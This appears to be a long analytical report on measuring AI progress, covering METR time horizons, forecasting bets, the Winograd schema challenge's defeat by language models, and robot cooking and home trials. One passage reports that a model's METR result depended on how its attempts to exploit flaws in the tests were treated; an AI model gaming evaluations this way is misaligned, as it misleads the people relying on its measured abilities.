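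chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. A model can also fail some tasks shorter than its horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

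Forecasters can check predictions about horizons quickly. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

On the same day, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January it had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The next month, METR already described the new set as "nearly saturated" in a progress report (METR, 2026). When a model completes nearly all of the tasks, its horizon depends on a few long ones and on small decisions in the analysis. When METR corrected one statistical mistake, recent models'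 50% horizons fell by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Cheating makes the measurements even less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests (METR, 2026).

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' results useful.

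Even with longer tasks, the time horizon will not measure all work. In a METR note (2026), one of the original paper's main authors says that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, so Wozniak's benchmark and the software tasks would have led to very different conclusions about the same model.

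Real office work may also be harder for AI than METR's tidy tasks. iXBT reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well below the level at which METR's measurements became unreliable in May. Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. The comparison is rough because researchers choose the agents' tasks and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. But it supports METR's warning that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job.

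The horizon is least useful at the high reliability the cook question demands. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, according to an estimate in METR's note. That is close to the 299 flawless dishes a robot would need to cook to show a failure rate of 1% or lower. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

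### Longer lists of tasks

Some forecasters keep concrete tasks but use more of them. On 30 December 2024 Marcus, who had sought a bet with Musk, made one instead with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives 2,000 dollars to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives 20,000 dollars to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, a bettor who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. Both men also pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so in practice they are betting on who picks the charities.

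Four of the tasks, those involving the film, the novel, the bug-free code and the mathematical proofs, come from the letter to Musk. The others are to write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts, to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, to write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and other physical tasks because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

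They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it. Brundage needs eight successes to win, but only seven of the tasks do not involve prize-calibre work. AI would have to do at least one of the other three, which hardly any person can do, so a system as capable as a typical professional would probably fail.

The judges also have more to decide than Metaculus administrators do. Marcus and Brundage choose the judges by mutual agreement, and the judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They must consider whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. They may therefore have to rule on a system that does not exist, whereas the robot cook milestone requires a public demonstration.

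Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, used pairs of tasks. In January 2026 she chose five areas and named for each an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored all ten as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
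| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a much better game, such as a ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
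| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. By mid-August it had done two, and probably three, with two more in doubt. She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones about 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Ten forecasts are too few to judge her accuracy, but the pairs are more informative than a single task. They suggest that AI was ahead of her expectations in mathematics and roughly on schedule in logistics, where it might be able to organize a birthday party but was far from able to organize a wedding.

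They also show how hard it is to score even a carefully chosen list. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and proof-checking software had verified them. When Cotra counted this as a success, several people replied that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, so she considered the prediction beaten in spirit. Someone who followed the prediction's exact wording, as Metaculus administrators do, would have to wait for the paper. Cotra also used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers about the birthday party.

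Cotra says that she picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Most benchmarks have the same bias, so a longer list or a larger index does not remove it if all of its tasks are easy to specify.

### What outsiders can check

Like Marcus, defenders of single tasks reply that a prediction should be easy to prove wrong. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) complains that people with confident opinions about AI will say it can never reason, but won't make a specific prediction, such as that it will never beat a person at Go.

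An index passes this test in principle, since someone could predict that no model will reach 190 by the end of 2027. But most people don't know what a model at 190 could do, and Epoch AI concedes that an index value "on its own, is an abstract number". Epoch publishes its code, so a statistician can challenge its calculations, but anyone can see when a robot fails to cook a meal. The finding about Anthropic's faster progress is even harder for outsiders to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

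A single task can also be worth doing for its own sake. Burnham argued on the podcast that benchmark designers should choose tasks people care about, so that a result matters even if it implies nothing about other tasks. His example was a set of unsolved math problems, each of which some mathematician wants solved. A robot that could cook in strangers' homes would likewise be useful to many people even if it could do nothing else.

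But outsiders can check only part of what the cook question requires. They can judge whether a dinner is edible, but they would have to rely on someone else's records to check the 1% limit on failures, much as they rely on Epoch's table of scores.

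## Whether a machine can pass without general competence: the Winograd record

Machines have already passed the Winograd schema challenge, so we know what kind of system can pass it. Levesque and his co-authors expected that a program would need common sense to work out what the pronouns refer to. By late 2019 a program could get 90% of them right, but even its developers warned against concluding that it had common sense.

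*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a history of the challenge written partly by people who took part in it. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped design the challenge, and Vid Kocijan had built one of the systems that defeated it. Their co-author Gary Marcus drafted the cook task with Davis a few months after the paper first appeared.

### From 58% to 90%

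Several people had predicted the outcome. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve it without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, who works on language processing, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack it. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring programs to explain their answers. The designers decided against this because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations.

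The contest took place only once, on 11 July 2016 at IJCAI, a large international AI conference. For the first round, the organisers took 60 ambiguous pronouns from existing texts, many of them children's books, instead of using Winograd schemas, which are slow to write. Davis, who wrote most of the published schemas, managed about three an hour. One of the pronouns came from a passage in *Little Women*, where Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as if it were her own. The baby is the mother's own, so "she" must be Mrs. March. Programs that did well enough on such questions would have gone on to a second round of real schemas.

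No contestant passed the Winograd Schema Challenge. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz count four contestants on their web page about the challenge, while Kocijan and colleagues count six systems. The best system, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, got 35 out of 60 right (58%). The organisers awarded no prize, and the sponsor later withdrew.

Even the winner's score of 58% overstates its ability. Most of the questions had two possible answers. If they all did, someone tossing a coin would match the winner, with at least 35 right, about one time in eight, and the best of four coin-tossers would do so about 40% of the time. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the examples published beforehand, and it did not help with new questions.

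Over the next few years researchers mostly tested their systems on 273 sentences from the published collection. The systems that did well were language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict missing words or the next word. Some researchers also fine-tuned their models, training them further on similar questions with the answers supplied.

| Date | System | Fine-tuned on similar questions | Score |
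|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Web searches and hand-written rules | No | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | A combination of 14 language models | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, from OpenAI | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | Kocijan's system, based on the model BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, from OpenAI | No | 88.3% |

Kocijan was a graduate student at the time, as Hovy had predicted. The paper describes his result as close to human performance, which seems generous. People scored about 92% in one study of these schemas, so his 72.5% is only about halfway between chance and that score.

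RoBERTa's 90.1% might not have won the contest, because a program also had to score within three points of the human testers. It would have met that requirement if the testers had scored 92%. But if they had scored 96.5%, as people did in tests for the paper that reported RoBERTa's result, it would have been 6.4 points behind.

### How a language model picks an answer

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, describe the basic technique. It does not need a parser, a database of facts, or any rules about objects and containers. Take Levesque's sentence about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big:

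1. Replace "it" with each candidate. This gives two sentences, one that ends "because the trophy is too big" and one that ends "because the suitcase is too big".
2. Have the language model estimate the probability of each sentence. The model assigns a probability to every word given the words before it, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole sentence.
3. Choose the candidate that makes the sentence more probable.

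Everything before the candidate is the same in both sentences, so it makes no difference to the comparison. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives these probabilities for the rest:

| | The trophy | The suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate comes next | 5% | 20% |
| "is too big" comes after it | 3% | 1% |
| "is too small" comes after it | 0.2% | 2.5% |

For "big", the trophy gets 5% × 3% = 0.15% and the suitcase gets 20% × 1% = 0.20%, so the model wrongly chooses the suitcase. For "small", the trophy gets 0.01% and the suitcase 0.5%, so it chooses the suitcase again, this time correctly. The model has learned something about sizes, but the higher probability it gives the word "suitcase" in general outweighs this.

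Trinh and Le therefore also tried leaving out the first row and comparing only the words that follow the candidate, which they called partial scoring. In the example, the trophy now scores higher for "big", by 3% to 1%, and the suitcase scores higher for "small", by 2.5% to 0.2%. The gain across the 273 sentences was smaller, with partial scoring raising one of their models from 53.8% to 56.4%.

They believed that their system had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". As evidence, they reported that in 97 of 133 cases, the two words that contributed most to its choice included the special word, such as "big", on which the answer is supposed to depend. But they had also tailored the system to the test, a mild case of what Hofstadter had feared. They searched a huge collection of web pages for the documents that shared the most phrases with the test questions and trained new models on nearly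 a million of them. The documents did not come with answers, yet one model trained on them alone scored 62.6%, more than a combination of ten earlier models.

The fine-tuned RoBERTa system that reached 90.1% also tries each candidate, but it learned how to score each version from tens of thousands of solved questions. Training adjusts the model until the right candidate usually gets the higher score. The model can learn about trophies and suitcases this way, but it can also learn any other pattern that happens to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

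### How questions give away their answers

Pairing the sentences defeats crude rules about word order, but a program can still use clues in the special word itself. In one published schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. A program can get both sentences right by associating "repaired" with "roof" and "removed" with "tree", without connecting the tree to the damage.

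Such associations can be hard to spot. In another example, Joe sells his house, buys a new one, and will soon be moving out of "it". A Google search reported 481,000 results for moving out of "his old house" and two for moving out of "his new house". According to Kocijan and colleagues, Paul Trichelair's group found that 37 of the 273 sentences were easy to solve from simple patterns like these. That is far too few to explain the 2019 results, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

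Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected there were also patterns nobody would notice in a single question. People who write many questions tend to repeat themselves, and a model can learn their habits. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) likewise says that checking questions one at a time may not be enough.

To build a larger and harder test, Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers 40 cents for each pair of sentences. The workers had to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, so that they wouldn't keep writing about the same things. Other workers then answered the questions and rejected those that were ambiguous or easy to solve by word association. Of 77,000 questions, about 53,000 survived. The researchers then applied an algorithm called AfLite, which works as follows:

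1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then throw those questions away. Use the model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions. Each classifier predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding.
3. Test each classifier on the questions it did not see in training. Every question starts out with about 50 predictions.
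4. Work out what share of these predictions is correct for each question. Among those with at least 75%, remove the 500 with the highest shares.
5. Repeat with the questions that are left, and stop when a round removes fewer than 500.

One pair that AfLite flagged was about a monkey who loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program could answer by matching the pleasant word to the thing he loves and the unpleasant word to the thing he ignores, without knowing what balls or blocks are. In one pair that survived, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school in one version and more time in the other.

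AfLite cannot detect whether a question is easy for a bad reason, though. If RoBERTa had answered a question using something like common sense, the answer might also be easy to read from the embedding, and AfLite would remove the question. WinoGrande was therefore bound to be hard for RoBERTa, whatever its abilities.

The filtered set had 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the number before filtering. People got 94.0% of the test questions right, and RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which AfLite had filtered out. RoBERTa scored 74.7% when trained on about 10,000 random questions from the larger pool, but did no better than chance when trained on the 9,248 filtered training questions. The model may have needed easier examples to learn what the task was, or the patterns that AfLite was meant to eliminate may still have been helping it on the test.

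Kocijan and colleagues criticize the result because AfLite often removes one sentence of a pair and keeps the other, so many questions lost the protection that pairs provide. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of unpaired questions at about a third, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. They also found questions that could still be answered by word association, such as one that asks whether the man diagnosed with anxiety or the one diagnosed with bipolar disorder had terrible nerves. Another gives the answer away by calling the tablecloths square before asking which things were square.

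When Anthony wrote the weak AGI question in January 2020, the best score on WinoGrande was about 79%. By 2021, a system called UNICORN, fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other common-sense questions, had reached 91.3%. That is above the 90% the weak AGI question requires, although UNICORN was nowhere near meeting the question's other conditions.

### What later checks found

In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the high scores by giving a model a point only if it answered both sentences of a pair correctly, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Under this rule, a RoBERTa model's score fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original schemas and from 71.5% to 58.5% on WinoGrande.

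Some drop in the score is inevitable, because one mistake now makes the whole pair count as wrong. On the original schemas, the model got both sentences right in 79.4% of pairs and 89.7% of sentences right overall, so it must have got exactly one right in nearly all the remaining pairs. This means that in about a fifth of the pairs it gave the same answer to both sentences, and the special word made no difference. In the other four-fifths it changed its answer when it should have, which it could not have done by always preferring the same noun.

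Elazar and colleagues also removed parts of the sentences that a reader would need to find the answer. Given only "because it is too large" and the two candidates, the model chose correctly for 64.9% of the original schemas, which shows that some of them can be solved without the missing text. On WinoGrande it scored only 53.1%, so the filtering seems to have helped. When Elazar and colleagues left out Trichelair's 37 easy sentences, the model's score fell only from 89.7% to 89.5%.

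In their most damaging test, Elazar and colleagues used models without fine-tuning. They rewrote the schemas so that a model had to choose the special word, such as "large" or "small" to complete "because the trophy is too ___." When they scored both sentences of each pair together, all the models performed at about chance. They concluded that the models had learned most of their apparent common sense from solved schemas, and that no such training set could cover all the facts people know about the world.

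GPT-3 doesn't fit this explanation, because it scored 88.3% without fine-tuning. But its training text included some of the original questions, which may have helped it. Levesque and his co-authors had warned that their test would resist web searches only if the answers were not online, and the collection had been online for years. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original schemas but only 1.7% of the WinoGrande validation set (22 questions).

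Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation either, because in June 2019 RoBERTa scored 89.0% on a version of the challenge whose test questions came from an unpublished collection.

Gevers and colleagues tested whether rewording the WinoGrande validation questions changes how well models answer them. They had five language models rephrase the questions so that the gap for the missing noun came at the end, then chose the best versions, corrected 433 by hand and discarded 82 questions as faulty. All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the new wording. Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 of the original Winograd schemas. People understand a sentence about as well when it is rephrased, so the drop suggests that the models depend on something other than the meaning.

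But the scoring changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues used Trinh and Le's partial scoring, which compares the probabilities of the words after the candidate. In the rephrased versions no words follow the candidate, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves, which a model's general preference for one noun can distort. They think this better measures whether a model can identify what the gap refers to, but accept that the change in scoring might explain some of the drop. Scores can depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Google's Gemma 2 27B got 66% on the original wording in this experiment, while its developers reported 83.7%.

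Gevers and colleagues found little sign that memorisation caused the drop. Models that had seen the 22 leaked questions in training did not do significantly better on them than on the others, though 22 questions are too few to detect a small effect. They also tested a sample of 100 questions whose answers had never been public, and most models also did worse on rephrased versions of those.

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and published WinoGrande scores for the current leaders are hard to find. The highest score Gevers and colleagues cite for a general-purpose model is GPT-4's 87.5%, from 2023. GPT-4 could write working programs and converse on almost any subject, neither of which UNICORN was built to do, yet it scored nearly four points lower than UNICORN had two years before. The two models may not have answered exactly the same questions, but the comparison still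 suggests that training for the test can matter more than general competence.

### A poor proxy or an early sign

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was a poor proxy. Its designers had assumed that a program that could solve the schemas would have common sense, and that it could then also act intelligently in general. Both assumptions were false. Kocijan and colleagues say they wrongly assumed that machines would have to resolve pronouns the way people do. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the result to the fate of the Turing test, which also had weaknesses that programs could exploit without human-level intelligence.

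There was good evidence for this conclusion. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for their choice from a list. The schemas also covered only a small part of what people know. Only one required reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs, and hardly any drew on crafts such as knitting. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any collection of small questions of a single type can test common sense adequately. They suggest using larger tasks, even if these are harder to mark, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Marcus's tasks involving a novel and a kitchen are much closer to these than to Winograd schemas.

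The poor-proxy account does not explain well what happened next. Language models trained on ever more text became the basis of GPT-4 and of the systems that by 2026 could complete software tasks that take people hours. Kocijan and colleagues were strictly right that a language model's success with the trophy sentence "is not even guaranteed to be progress" towards reliable common sense. But if the models had passed by tricks that worked only on pronouns, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the same approach worked on so much else.

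In 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, a different task from finding the noun that fits a gap. Fine-tuning it on the WinoGrande schemas beforehand raised its score from 86.4% to 90.6%. The model had probably learned something of wider use from the schemas, though they cautioned that both tests might contain the same kinds of clues that give away the answers.

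The other interpretation is that the pass was an early sign of general ability. Its supporters can point out that years of hand-written rules had failed to solve the challenge, and then a technique that needed very little knowledge of pronouns solved it within about 18 months. Someone who took this interpretation seriously in 2019 would have been better prepared for the next few years than someone who dismissed the pass as a trick.

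But this account relies on hindsight. Programs also took decades to beat the best human players at chess and Go, and those programs did not turn into general assistants. In 2019, a pass alone could not show whether this was another narrow win or an early sign of general ability, or how long general ability would take to arrive. The early-sign account also does not easily explain why RoBERTa and UNICORN got the highest scores, since they were much less versatile than the GPT models that scored almost as high.

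The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. There is strong evidence that a system could pass without being generally competent. Narrow systems passed far more often than the designers had expected, so a pass was weak evidence of general competence. The schemas were more informative about whether the method behind a system would lead to general competence, provided one knew how the system had been trained.

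GPT-3's 88.3% was probably better evidence on that second question than RoBERTa's 90.1%. Even if GPT-3 had seen some of the questions, nobody had trained it specifically to answer them, and it could do many other things. A milestone question with a threshold of 90% would have counted RoBERTa as a success and GPT-3 as a failure. The cook question has a similar limitation, because a robot that can only cook could satisfy it.

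## How close robots are to the cook standard

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial in which a robot cooked full meals in unfamiliar kitchens without help. Robots have made beds and folded towels in unfamiliar homes. Others have cooked kebabs, noodles and a burger, but their makers have said little about how often the robots fail, and a person helped control at least one of them remotely.

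### What a trial would have to record

A log of every dish a robot attempts would be good evidence of how close robots are to the cook standard. For each dish, it would record the kitchen, the recipe, the time taken, whether the result was edible and recognisable, and any help from a person.

Developers may train the robot as much as they like outside the test kitchens, apparently even on the same twenty recipes. Metaculus allows up to a week of learning in each new kitchen, so the log would also need the date the robot arrived in each one. The log would have 20 lines if the twenty dishes are a total, or 60 if the robot must cook twenty in each kitchen.

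The time limit, 130% of a professional's time, applies to the whole meal, so slow handling matters less if the food spends a long time in the oven. A developer who could choose the recipes could make the limit easier to meet by choosing such dishes. If a robot took 2.5 times as long as a professional to handle anything, a dish with ten minutes of handling and 50 minutes of baking would take it 75 minutes, within the limit of 78. A stir-fry with 15 minutes of chopping and five of frying would take it at least 42 minutes, over the limit of 26.

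People can help a robot to different degrees. A person might move the robot's arms by remote control, tell it what to do next, chop the onions beforehand, or pick up a dropped spoon once a day. Remote control would surely disqualify the robot, but the other cases are less clear, and viewers of a short video could easily miss them.

### How many dishes would show a 1% failure rate

The calculation behind the figure of 299 flawless dishes also shows what shorter runs can prove. For a run of n dishes and a true failure rate of p, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives

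p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A flawless run rules out any higher failure rate with 95% confidence. For long runs, p is roughly 3 divided by n.

| Dishes in a row without a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above 13.9% |
| 60 | Above 4.9% |
| 100 | Above 3.0% |
| 299 | Above 1.0% |

If the question means twenty dishes per kitchen, the evidence is therefore about three times as strong, but still far short of the 1% limit.

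A robot would need a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of cooking 299 dishes in a row without a failure. One that fails at one dish in 200, half the permitted rate, would succeed only 22% of the time. If the testers allowed one failure, they would need 473 dishes to reach the same confidence. A well-funded company could run either test. At 52 minutes a dish, 299 dishes would take about 260 hours, or 11 days of cooking round the clock.

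The calculation also treats all dishes as equally hard. Suppose a robot never fails at nineteen of its recipes but ruins the twentieth a third of the time. Its overall failure rate is 1.7%, which is too high, yet it has a two-in-three chance of cooking all twenty once without a failure.

The individual steps in a dish must be even more reliable. If a dish takes 30 steps and every one has to succeed, each step must succeed about 99.97% of the time (0.99 to the power of 1/30), which allows about one failure in 3,000 steps.

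*Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), assesses what robots can do without human control, and its figures show how rare such reliability is. Roboticists interviewed for the report put the success rate of warehouse picking robots at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. If a robot succeeded 99.9% of the time at each of a dish's thirty steps, it would still fail on about 3% of dishes, three times the permitted rate. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five failures. Even this record is not quite enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 1%.

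Success rates drop quickly when the objects vary more. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reports a 95% success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain put the company's average at around 52% on its "Robot Olympics", a set of fiddly chores that included making a peanut butter sandwich and opening a lock with a key.

A robot can make mistakes and still finish the dish if it detects them in time. If it recovered from nine slips out of ten, it could slip about once in 300 steps instead of once in 3,000 and succeed just as often. Recovery is easy in folding, because the robot can put a badly folded towel back on the table. Rivière and Denain point out that timing makes some cooking errors impossible to undo. A robot that drops its spoon can pick it up again, but by then the garlic may have burnt.

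### Robots in homes they have not seen

The best evidence on robots in unfamiliar homes comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots, controlled by an AI model called Helix 2.5, to work there without any new training.

Figure gave the robots three chores: putting scattered toys in a basket, folding towels and putting them away, and making a bed. It had trained the model for each chore, but with data from other places, according to Леви's article *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The scoring was strict, and an attempt failed if the robot left even one of about 15 toys on the floor. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

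Figure also tested an otherwise comparable model that had not first been trained on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That model completed only 9% of its attempts, according to Gulf News, or 8.3%, according to Леви. People film themselves with a phone app or wearable cameras, and Figure claims to receive about 35 minutes of new video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours.

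This result bears on Marcus's argument about the long tail. More data helped a great deal, but the robots still failed 44% of the time. Without a breakdown of those failures, it is unclear whether odd furniture and strange towels caused them or whether the robots fail as often in familiar rooms.

The test is a good model for the cook question's unfamiliar kitchens, and it is stricter in one way, because the robots had no week to learn where things were. The robots fall far short on reliability. A robot that succeeded at 56% of its dishes would cook twenty in a row successfully about once in 93,000 tries. The robots probably succeeded at individual movements much more often than 56% of the time. If they finished the toy chore at the overall rate, and each toy was an independent step, they put away about 96% of the toys correctly. Finishing the whole chore 99% of the time would require a 99.93%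 success rate for each toy.

No independent reviewers have checked the results, and Figure chose the homes, the chores and the scoring. Adcock posted four hours of public footage, but that would allow only 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so at normal speed it can show only a fraction of them. Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

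Musk, whose company Tesla is building a rival robot, has complained that such demonstrations are often staged. He said that a humanoid robot told to pick up an apple would fail if someone moved the table. On 23 November Adcock replied with a 41-second video in which a person moves the table and Figure's robot finds the apple again. The video addresses Musk's example, but it shows only one apple and one table. Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*, an article on a Bulgarian news site, points out that a robot can perform familiar actions in a scene that is new to it.

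Physical Intelligence has done more in kitchens. Its model π0.5, from April 2025, tidied rooms in homes that were not in its training data. To test how much this depended on varied training data, the company trained another version without data from stationary robots in many other homes. The success rate fell from 83% to 57% on familiar kinds of task, and the share of instructions that the robot followed fell from 94% to 33% on unfamiliar ones.

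A year later, Ai, Amin and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it (*π0.7*). In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, such as to put something away or wipe up a spill. They report high success rates, but these are the share of instructions the robot followed, not the share of scenarios it completed. A robot that follows 90% of its instructions will complete a sequence of five only 59% of the time.

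π0.7 can also do many of the small jobs that cooking consists of. It can slice a whole courgette, peel carrots and cucumbers, make a peanut butter sandwich, and scoop rice into a rice cooker. But it could not combine such skills into a longer new task by itself. Ai and colleagues write that simply asking it to cook a sweet potato "would not work", because the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes.

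They got around this by having a person coach the robot through the job in an unfamiliar setting, telling it, for example, to open the air fryer and pick up the sweet potato. They then used these sessions to train a second model to give the instructions instead, and the robot did roughly as well with this model as with the human coach. In this way the robot learned to load and unload an air fryer and to toast a bagel, although none of its own training data showed a robot doing these jobs.

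The cook question may well allow coaching. A new cook would expect someone to explain the oven, and a week is plenty of time for that. It is less clear whether the coach could also spend the week talking the robot through the recipes. Either way, an air-fried sweet potato would not count as a dish, because it has one ingredient instead of the required three.

### Robots that cook

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain put "cook simple meals" in the lowest of their five categories, "early research stage", meaning robots had shown only fragments of the task. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were two categories higher. To pass their cooking test, a robot must make a simple sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the chopping and peeling, and be able to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Only specialised machines had made pasta or a salad, and no robot had tried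 to learn new recipes this way.

The most capable system found was Zippy, a set of robotic arms used by professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars. It can cook meat on a hotplate and adapt to what is in the pan, but in the demonstrations people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Other robots had fried shrimp, made an omelette, or assembled a peanut butter sandwich.

Rivière and Denain's test is easier than the cook question in some ways, since it needs only a few dishes and tolerates more mistakes than an average person would make. But it also requires the robot to learn from a few examples, whereas a company could spend years training its robot on twenty recipes for the cook question. Rivière and Denain also consider the robots fast enough already, but they are too slow for the cook question. Zippy works at roughly 60% of human speed, so a meal that takes a person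 40 minutes would take it about 67, and the limit is 52. The sandwich robot took about 2.5 times as long as a person.

Robots have since cooked more ambitious food. In July 2026 a humanoid robot grilled kebabs and made hand-pulled noodles before an audience in Yining, in China's Xinjiang region. Noodle dough has to stretch without tearing, and the robot used touch sensors in its hands to control the pressure. SANA's *روبوت بشري ينجح في إعداد الكباب والنودلز خلال عرض حي في الصين*, a report from the Syrian state news agency, says that the robot learned the basic skills in less than a week, but that its developers consider it far from the level of professional cooks. The performance was part of the build-up to a robot sports event in Beijing. A live show is harder to edit than a video, but the developers still prepare the setting.

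The SeeLight S1, from the Chinese company GigaAI, has been demonstrated in a setting closer to ordinary domestic life. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes how, in a model apartment in Wuhan, the robot responded to a spoken request for breakfast by fetching bread, heating fried chicken in a microwave and serving the meal in under eight minutes. A second robot took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

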